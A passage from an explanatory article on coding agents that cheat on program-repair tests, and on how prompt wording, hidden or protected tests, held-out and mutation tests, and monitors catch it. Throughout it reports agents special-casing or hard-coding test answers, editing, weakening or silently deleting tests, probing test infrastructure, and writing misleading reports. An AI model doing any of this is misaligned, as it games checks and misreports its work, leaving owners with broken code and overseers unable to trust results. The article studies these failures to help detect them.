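| D | Follow the specification, examine the tests critically, stop and explain if one is flawed, and do not shape the code to pass it |

With wordings A and B, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the tasks. With D, the strict wording, o3 cheated on 33% and GPT-5 on 1%, down from a high of 92%. The wording made no statistically significant difference to how well the models did on the original tasks.

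Removing "pass all tests" from the request had little effect by itself. A model that can see the tests apparently still tries to pass them unless the request includes instructions for handling incorrect tests.

The effect was much smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where agents work on whole projects. Changing the wording from something like B to a version of D reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The prompt may be part of the reason. The example that Zhong and colleagues print tells the agent to stop if it finds a flawed test, but doesn't ask it to explain the flaw. It also later tells the agent to keep iterating if tests fail.

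Faults in the benchmark may also explain some of the remaining cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the SWE-bench tasks, dropped 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. An agent that fixes such a file may be doing what a developer would want, but the resulting pass would count as cheating.

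### Do the results hold for newer models?

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven newer models 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They didn't say which requirement took priority. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Gemini 3.6 Flash in all of its runs, and the other three models in 65% to 69%.

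The researchers then added an instruction, much like the shop's fourth clause, that the specification takes priority, that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and that such a report is acceptable. In 280 runs with this instruction, no model cheated, and in 279 the agent reported the conflict. In the matching runs without it, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time. The researchers kept the sentence about accepting the task when all tests passed, so the agents were still under pressure to pass them.

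This is the best evidence for the fourth clause, but the tasks were tiny, and each had a contradiction that was easy to spot. For example, one asked for a palindrome checker that ignores punctuation, but its test required the checker to count punctuation. The researchers also added this condition after their registered experiment.

A single sentence in the prompt also had a large effect on cheating in a benchmark. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran Sonnet 5.5 on 60 of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, and the model cheated on 22. Ghosh then tried four additions to the prompt, one at a time. Three were statements that someone would review the work or that the session was recorded, and these reduced the count to between 6 and 8. The fourth, a plain rule against special-casing tests, reduced it to 1. The number of ordinary tasks the model solved barely changed. The rule worked even though, in Jesse's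 experience, models are bad at following "don't" rules.

Sonnet 5.5 cheated on more than a third of Ghosh's tasks but on none of Ozer and Nti's, so a wording that works in one setting needs testing in another. Models still often cheat on the harder SWE-bench tasks, even with strict wording. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) kept the benchmark's own strict prompt for the conflicting tasks. Four Claude models, from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8, cheated on 28% to 30% of these tasks, and Claude Fable 5 cheated on 18%.

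Strict wording can also change how models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports tests of 22 models on security puzzles, where increasingly strict prompts reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 18.6% and then 8.5%. But eight models still cheated successfully under the strictest prompt, and seven began to probe the testing infrastructure, which they had not done before. *Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's tests on impossible tasks in a graphical interface, where Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more often with a prompt against cheating than without one (31.6% against 24.0%), while Claude Mythos Preview cheated less often.

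### The description can be the thing that is wrong

Giving the description priority is safe only if the description is current. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes the opposite conflict, in which a project's code was right and its instruction file for agents was out of date. Agents followed the existing code in about 4% of their choices. Adding one sentence raised this to 91.4%. Without that sentence, the agent Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the old instructions in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

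So no single order of priority suits every project. The owner has to decide which of the description, the code and the tests is most likely to be current, and say so in the request.

If the documented test command is outdated, it can also appear to succeed without running any tests, as in one case in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026). A request that includes a test command should therefore ask the agent to report how many tests ran.

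### A way to stop

In their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues required agents to complete a fixed number of turns, so an agent that followed the instruction to stop at a flawed test could not end the run.

The researchers then let agents that found an error in the task submit a short phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. GPT-5's drop was 45 percentage points, compared with 12 from stricter wording on the same tasks. Success on the original tasks fell only slightly, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on tasks they could have solved.

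The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. That model usually cheated by editing the test, so it may have treated a flawed test as something to repair instead of a reason to stop.

Allowing several submissions had the opposite effect, raising average cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%, but it also raised success on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many tasks are impossible. If one task in 50 is, then repeated attempts add about 2.9 solved tasks and 0.1 cheats for every 100 tasks. A cheat would have to do about 29 times as much harm as a solved task does good before a single attempt became the better policy. (This flatters repeated attempts a little, since some passes on the original tasks also involved cheating.)

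The way a request describes past failures may also affect how often models cheat. In an exploratory analysis of three models that cheated, Ozer and Nti found that a prompt about repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown made no difference. The prompt about failure had no effect when their added instruction told agents what to do about a contradictory test.

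### Hidden and read-only tests

An owner can also restrict access to the tests instead of relying on instructions. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents solved fewer of the original tasks. An agent that can't read the tests has to work out what the program should do from the description alone.

Read-only tests avoided most of that loss. Agents could read the tests, and the researchers undid any edits before scoring. This worked particularly well for Opus 4.1, but it couldn't prevent special-casing or code that changes how comparison works.

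Those other methods now seem to be more common on small tasks. Ozer and Nti's agents cheated in 467 runs but edited the test file in only 27 of them. In the rest, the agent changed its own program to satisfy the bad test, so read-only tests would not have prevented the cheating.

Making a wrong test read-only can make the result worse, because an agent that is still trying to pass every test will change the program to fit the wrong one. An agent that may not edit tests should therefore be allowed to leave a test failing.

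*ExecCritic* (2026) describes a repair procedure in which the agent can't see the test but can have it run on its patch and read the feedback. The patch contains only changes to non-test files. The instructions warn that the test "may be incomplete, over-specific, or wrong" and that a failure doesn't by itself prove the repair wrong. After five revisions, the system submits the latest patch even if the test still fails.

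### When a test should change

Sometimes the test has to change. Developers changed their tests in over a third of the Java builds that jKali patched. A ban on all changes to test files would also stop agents from adding useful tests. In the study by Goel and colleagues, agents edited a test file in 81.5% of their patches for SWE-bench Verified. The added tests caught more of the planted bugs than the existing tests in the same files, and caught 22.7% of those that the benchmark's own tests had missed.

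Letting an agent add tests but not change existing ones would avoid part of this drawback. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of how agents fix performance problems, 56% of the 472 fixes that touched tests only added new cases, 44% modified existing ones, and three removed tests. So an agent that may only add tests would often need someone else to finish the work.

The alternative is to let agents update tests when they judge it right, but Liang and colleagues found that agents can extend this permission to cases where updating the test is wrong. They gave models ten legitimate repairs in which the program was correct and read-only, and the test was out of date. The project's history showed that the developers had changed the program's behaviour on purpose, so updating the test was right. The notes the models kept for later sessions often included a rule to update the test whenever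 it conflicted with the program.

The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the read-only program had a broken safeguard and the test was correct. One program, for example, gave an unknown user administrator rights. In 82% of runs with its notes, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% of runs without any memory. The notes also raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's rate hardly changed.

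In 79% of the altered tests, the model kept the same call and replaced the expected answer with the faulty one. Such a test does more harm than a deleted one, because it will fail when someone repairs the program. A check for missing tests would not have detected these changes, since no Claude model deleted a test or an assertion in these runs.

In both situations the agent sees a program and a test that disagree. It can tell the situations apart only by evidence of what the developers wanted, such as a recorded decision to change the behaviour. Permission to change a test should therefore specify the test and the decision behind the change, and should expire when the task ends.

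Three rules are possible:

| Rule | If the test is right | If the test is wrong or out of date | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits to existing tests | The test survives | The test stays wrong, and the agent may bend the program to fit it | Some legitimate work has to wait |
| A separate change that a person approves | The reviewer can refuse the edit | The reviewer can accept it | The reviewer's time |
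| Free to edit, with a duty to report | The agent may weaken the test | The agent can correct it at once | The owner depends on the report |

A duty to report is the weakest protection on its own. Ozer and Nti had two language models read the reports from all 467 runs with cheating, and both found a clear explanation of the conflict in only 30%. The rate ranged from 0 of 120 for Gemini to 70 of 83 for Kimi K3. In one run, GPT-5.6 wrote in a wrong answer to satisfy the bad test, and its report called that answer a "calibration expectation". However, the original instructions had not asked agents to report conflicts. Once the researchers added that request, almost all did. For edits to tests, the owner can also compare the report with the diff.

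*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a case study of agents assigned to repair broken tests, concludes that a person should validate any change to what a test asserts, and any removal of a test, because agents lack reliable access to the test's purpose. In one case, an agent replaced a check with a weaker one. In another case, after several failed attempts to repair a navigation test, an agent silently removed it and then reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed.

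*FrogNano* offers reviewers a workable way to tell a correction from a weakening, which is to check whether the new assertion would be true of the correct program. Changing Test 2 from 31 to 30 meets this condition, but changing a test for HALF from 15 to 30 does not. An assertion that is true of any program, such as `assert True`, also meets the condition, so the guidelines separately flag edits that leave a test unable to fail.

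These rules work well together, although the experiments tested parts of them and never all three at once. During a repair, the agent leaves existing tests alone, may add new ones, and reports any test that appears wrong. A person then decides whether to change that test, and any change goes in a separate patch. Approving a one-line change to an expected answer takes little time, so the delay should be acceptable for most projects. A project that changes hundreds of expected outputs at once, as can happen in a redesign, will need to approve them in groups.

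Suppose the shop decides that OLD should now take 10% off. The agent adds it to `RATES`, Test 2 fails because the basket now costs 27, and the agent reports why. Changing the expected answer from 30 to 27 is correct. But Test 2 was also the shop's only test of an unknown code, and OLD is no longer unknown. A reviewer who looks at the test change separately might notice this and ask for a new test with GONE.

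## How should a finished repair be judged?

The shop still has to check the response, however carefully it words its request. The table applies five checks separately to four of the responses from the first section. The one-line fix with `get` passes all five.

| Check | Skipped test | Disabled branch | Special case | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run Tests 1 and 2 from a protected copy | **fails** | passes | passes | passes |
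| Run a pass-to-pass test with HALF | passes | **fails** | passes | passes |
| Run a held-out test with GONE | **fails** | passes | **fails** | passes |
| Compare the old and new programs on many baskets | **fails** | **fails** | **fails** | raises one question |
| Read the diff | skip marker visible | `if False:` visible | `"OLD"` visible | needless code visible |

The checks are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Reading the diff can catch everything in a function this small, but a reader may overlook any of these edits in a long diff.

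### Running the original tests from a protected copy

A protected copy is a copy of the tests, saved before the repair, that the repairer cannot edit. The judge replaces the repairer's test files with this copy and then runs the tests. According to Goel and colleagues, SWE-bench's grading resets the test files in this way, so an agent's changes to them do not affect the result. In the discount example, restoring the copy removes the skip marker, so Test 2 runs and the checkout crashes.

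Tom Everitt and colleagues have studied the same idea in reinforcement learning agents that can alter their own reward function. If an agent judges every future state by its current reward function, it gains nothing by switching to an easier one. The drawback in both settings is that a mistaken standard also stays in force. If someone has mistyped Test 2 so that it expects 31, the protected copy will reject the correct fix.

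The copy should include everything that affects the verdict, such as the settings files and the software that reads the results. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, examined 33 studies of how researchers test repairs. In one of them, UTBoost, correcting the software that reads SWE-bench's test logs alone changed the outcome for 64 patches in one subset of the benchmark and 79 in another, overlapping subset. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the result of every test, so that nobody mistakes a skipped test or a misread log for a pass.

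If the setup is secure, tampering should not pay. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed the steps that one of their models took on its training tasks:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | | 60.0% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the software that runs them | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
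| Retrieving the published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The team see the lower success rates as a sign that securing the environment made tampering less rewarding. But the measures they describe, deleting later changes from each project's history and switching off network access where a task didn't need it, don't directly protect the tests. An agent may also tamper mainly on tasks it is already failing, which would produce the same pattern even if tampering helped.

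Comparing the protected copy with the files the repairer left also reveals any edits to the tests, with little extra work. An edit doesn't necessarily mean the repair is bad. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard algorithm problems in a folder where they could edit the tests. Google's Gemini CLI edited the testing script once and deleted it in five other runs, after its program had passed. All six programs also passed the held-out tests. Edit detection therefore measures the agent's conduct, which a benchmark should report separately from whether the program works.

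### Pass-to-pass tests

A pass-to-pass test with HALF catches the disabled branch. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting pass-to-pass results separately from fail-to-pass results.

In an experiment on 449 tasks, a repair system used tests that another tool had generated from each task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 patches that passed those tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's own tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 such patches failed. In another part of the experiment, the system was given the benchmark's real fail-to-pass tests. Some of its patches passed them but still broke behaviour that the hidden regression tests checked.

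A pass-to-pass test protects a feature only if breaking the feature would make the test fail. Agents often write tests that would still pass. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write tests for existing code. The researchers ran the tests on the working code, then replaced that code with a stub that did nothing and ran them again. A good set of tests should pass the first time and fail the second.

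In one task, GPT-5.4 tested a function that applies rules to incoming email. Its test used only messages that had already been read, and checked that the function returned 0, made no calls to the mail server and left two messages in place. A function containing only `return 0` would pass all three checks. The reference tests used unread messages and checked that the function marked them as read. Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents usually test what a function should do and rarely test what it should leave unchanged.

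### Testing the tests with deliberate faults

Replacing a function with a stub is a crude form of mutation testing, which puts small faults into a program and checks whether the tests detect them (*Probe to Generate*, 2026). Each faulty version is called a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

Here are six mutants of the correctly repaired discount function:

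| Change to the correct function | Tests 1 and 2 | Tests 1 and 2 plus HALF |
|---|---|---|
| `sum(prices)` becomes `max(prices)` | caught | caught |
| The default rate 0 becomes 1 | caught | caught |
| `1 -` becomes `1 +` | missed | caught |
| `*` becomes `/` | missed | caught |
| `is not None` becomes `is None` | missed | caught |
| The whole body becomes `return 30` | missed | caught |

The shop's two tests detect 2 of the 6 mutants. Adding the test with HALF raises the score to 6 out of 6, but the special case for OLD still passes all three tests. None of these mutants resembles a special case, so the perfect score doesn't show that the shop needs a test with GONE.

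*SWE-ABS* (2026) uses mutants that are harder for tests to catch. A language model writes faulty versions of the human fix that pass the existing tests. A second step checks whether each one concerns the reported issue and behaves differently from the fix. A model doing this for the checkout could well produce the special case.

According to Wu and colleagues, the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Some of those rejections may be unfair, because tests built from one human fix can require its incidental details. In an earlier draft, the researchers found new tests of this kind in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them.

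Mutants can also be used to measure the quality of agents' tests. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote test suites for 165 open-source applications from written descriptions, and each mutant broke one requirement. The strongest agent's tests caught just over half of the mutants. In Goel and colleagues' study, agents tested repairs they had just made, and their tests caught 68% of mutants, compared with 77% for the benchmark's own tests. But the agents' tests caught only 31% of the faults in code that the task had not needed, so over-editing also adds code that the agent's tests cover poorly.

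A harder standard is whether tests can sort real patches into right and wrong. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, which applies this standard using 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks. The best configuration wrote tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it on 59.3% of tasks. On only 9.2% of tasks did the tests also accept every sampled patch labelled correct and reject every one labelled incorrect. The 9.2% would fall with a larger sample, since a single misjudged patch counts as failure. Still, tests that can tell the faulty program from one good fix may not be able to tell good fixes from bad ones.

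### Held-out tests

A test with GONE reliably catches the special case only if the repairer has never seen the test and can't try again after learning its result. Wu and colleagues count a test as visible whenever its result guides the repair, even if its text stays secret. Once the shop has told an agent that a hidden test fails, the shop needs a different hidden test for the final judgement.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much visible tests can exaggerate success. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine the same features. Their measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

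$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The gap between visible and held-out scores grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The fit was loose (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

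In the most blatant case, an agent that was meant to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

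Zhao and colleagues call the gap between visible and held-out test results a measure of reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked on their own but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for joining tables did not share information with its code for grouping rows. The gap is therefore better read as how much visible tests overstate success, whatever the cause. The tasks involved writing programs from scratch, so the gaps may differ in size for repairs.

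Showing the agents more tests did not reliably help. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

Held-out tests can also miss shortcuts. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, with a maximum of ten per problem. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven of those were reward hacking and three relied on a shortcut that did not solve the general problem, but the other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcuts, all by Claude Code, passed the held-out tests.

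Holding back a random sample of weak tests can miss a bad repair because the sample has the same weaknesses as the rest. If every test in the shop's suite used OLD as its unknown code, holding back a third of them would not catch a repair that treats OLD as a special case. A held-out test has to vary whatever a repairer might have fitted the repair to, which in the checkout is the unknown code.

### Comparing the old and new programs

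Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences. Benchmarks usually compare a patch with the human fix. The shop has no such fix, but it does have the old program, which is right about everything except unknown codes. It could generate a thousand baskets and try each one without a code, with HALF and with a random string. Then it could apply two rules:

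- If the old program worked on an input, the new one must give the same answer.
- If the old program crashed on an unknown code, the new one must return the full price.

The disabled branch breaks the first rule, since HALF no longer takes anything off. The special case and the skipped test break the second rule. The full rewrite satisfies both, but the comparison may show another difference in behavior. If other shop code passes `None` instead of a list of prices, the old function raises a `TypeError` and the rewritten one raises a `ValueError`. That matters only if some code catches the `TypeError`, so a person has to decide.

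Many of the differences found in real projects are just as hard to settle. When Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the SWE-bench patches that behaved differently from the human fix, they judged only 4 correct and could not decide about 51. Comparing a patch's behavior with that of the human fix still adds a good deal to ordinary testing. Wu and colleagues point out that it flagged 215 patches that had passed the developers' full test suites.

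The choice of inputs matters a lot. Wang and colleagues wrote tests that targeted the code each patch changed. They also tried two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, which could run on only 14.8% of the tasks and found no differences between the patches and the human fixes.

Comparing patches with the human fix can also correct human judgement. Wu and colleagues report a study of 638 Java patches, of which researchers had labelled 381 wrong and 257 correct. Random testing against the human fix flagged 274 of the patches labelled wrong and 16 of those labelled correct. On inspection, ten of those 16 had been mislabelled and the other six were false alarms.

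A check that rejects many bad patches can still do harm if it also discards good ones. The check by Xiong and colleagues, which compares the statements that run before and after a repair, rejected no correct patches in their main experiment. But in a later study cited by Wu and colleagues, applying the check to the output of ten repair tools reduced the number of correct top-ranked patches from 176 to 127.

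### When the only goal is no crash

Security repair often starts from a single input that crashes a program, so "no crash" is the natural goal. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many semi-random inputs, finds many such crashes. Meta (2025) built the AutoPatchBench benchmark from 136 crashes that fuzzing had found in real C and C++ projects.

Meta tested several language models on the 113 simpler cases. Each model was given the code near the crash and could retry until the program compiled and no longer crashed on the original input. The models achieved this in about 60% of cases. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its internal state with that of the human-fixed version. Only 5% to 11% of cases passed both checks.

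Security experts reviewed 44 patches, all by Llama 4 Maverick, that had survived the fuzzing:

| | Experts accepted | Experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the comparison | 5 | 7 |
| Failed the comparison | 0 | 32 |

The comparison caught most of the wrong patches without rejecting any good ones, though five good patches are too few to be sure that it wouldn't. More than half of the patches that passed were still wrong. Meta also observed that when it asked models to retry in the same session, they more often removed or altered code just to stop the crash. Meta suggests letting a model answer that it cannot fix the problem, although this might lower the success rate.

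These were early-2025 models using a simple tool that never ran the projects' own tests. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested three stronger repair tools on 209 vulnerabilities, each with two language models. The tools produced 2,952 patches that stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests, but 1,250 of them (42.3%) failed the test that the project's developers had written for their own fix. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, every patch that had passed the earlier checks failed this test.

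One automated repair to PHP's `range` function resembles the disabled branch. The function produces a list of numbers or letters, and it crashed on some mixtures of the two. Given 9.9 and the text "0", it should count down from 9.9 in steps of one. The developers corrected the faulty condition so that it did. A repair tool instead inserted a check that raises an error unless both values are text, which stopped the crash but removed a documented feature. The user at least sees an error message, whereas the shop's customers would pay too much without any warning.

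The 42.3% probably includes some acceptable patches, because some developer tests check the exact wording of an error message. Some bad patches also passed the new tests. Yu and colleagues compared all 1,702 passing patches with the developers' own patches. They judged about three quarters equivalent, but found that 10% were wrong and only bypassed a check.

### Reviewing the diff and the steps

A reviewer can catch problems that no test covers. In the checkout, anyone who reads `code != "OLD"` in the diff will wonder why that code is special. Reviewing the agent's steps also reveals what the diff doesn't show, such as whether the agent looked up the answer or switched off a check and later restored it.

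Human review is the traditional standard, and it is stricter than the tests. Goel and colleagues cite a study by METR in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench. But reviewers don't always agree. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements on each, and all five agreed on 118 of them.

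Needless edits make a repair harder to judge, because a reviewer cannot safely skip them. Goel and colleagues tested the code blocks that tasks had not needed and found that 89% changed how the program behaved.

The repairer can remove some of the unneeded changes first, but tests are a poor guide to which changes those are. Goel and colleagues had a program undo each block of a patch and leave it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. This removed 67% of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and about 11% of the patches stopped solving their task. Most of the mistaken removals were of features that neither set of tests exercised, so the program could delete them and still meet its goal of no failing tests. When the researchers instead asked each model to justify every piece of its diff, the models found only 36% of the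 unneeded blocks but broke only 1.8% of the patches.

Language models can also act as reviewers. In *EVILGENIE*, a model read each problem and the finished program, then judged whether the program was an honest attempt. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that such judges work better than held-out tests, but there were only 12 true cases of cheating in 308 runs. The problems were also short algorithm tasks, which are easy to review. On the larger projects in *ImpossibleBench*, a model judge missed over a third of the cheats.

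The Qwen Team used a monitor to review an agent's steps during training. It logged the commands, network access and edits in each run, and reduced the reward when they matched a list of suspicious patterns. A reviewing agent regularly examined new runs and added any new tricks to the list. The figures are averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
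|---|---|---|
| Passed without a listed shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed using a listed shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Judged by passes alone, the model trained with the monitor looks worse, although it solved far more tasks honestly.

The fall from 28.6% to 0.6% has two weaknesses as evidence. The same monitor trained the model and counted the cheats, so a trick that it could not recognise would lower the second figure without any improvement in behaviour. The patterns that the team describe also mostly concern looking up the published fix, not weakening tests or removing features. (The team also credit a judge that screens out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, but the comparison in the table varies only the monitor.)

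### What a repair benchmark should report

A single pass rate cannot distinguish the shop's five responses, so a repair benchmark should report at least four figures together:

| Figure | How to measure it | The shop's five responses |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of runs that pass the protected and held-out tests, with undecided cases listed separately | 2 of 5 |
| Behaviour kept | Share of runs after which everything that worked before still works | 4 of 5 |
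| Edit size | Excess over the known fix, for correct repairs only | 0 and 0.59 |
| Tampering rate | Share of runs, successful or not, in which the repairer weakened or bypassed a test | 1 of 5 |

An evaluation should report separately how much of the program's behaviour a repair keeps, because some failed repairs do more harm than others. The special case leaves the shop no worse off, while the disabled branch overcharges customers. Meta already does something similar in AutoPatchBench. Its documentation lists side by side the share of cases with a patch, the share that survive fuzzing and the share judged correct.

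Edit size should be measured only for correct repairs, since an unchanged program has the smallest diff. The measure fix<sub>*p*</sub>@*k* combines edit size with correctness, but a low score does not show whether the repairs were incorrect or too large. Changes to tests should be counted separately from changes to code, so that an agent is not penalized for writing useful tests.

Goel and colleagues suggest reporting the share of a patch's code blocks that the task needed, alongside the same figure for the developers' patch. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified (80.6% and 81.4%), but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet. The comparison with developers is less stable, because the agents' slight advantage became a slight disadvantage when the researchers also counted a block as needed if it matched the developers'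 change in behaviour.

The tampering rate should include failed runs because agents sometimes cheat and still fail. In *EVILGENIE*, some of Claude Code's attempts to hard-code answers failed even the visible tests. Hard-coding does not count as tampering here because it leaves the tests unchanged, so a benchmark of reward hacking would need to count both.

Undecided cases need to be reported separately because they can outnumber the rest. Of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues inspected, between 29% and 95% were wrong, depending on how many of the undecided patches were wrong.
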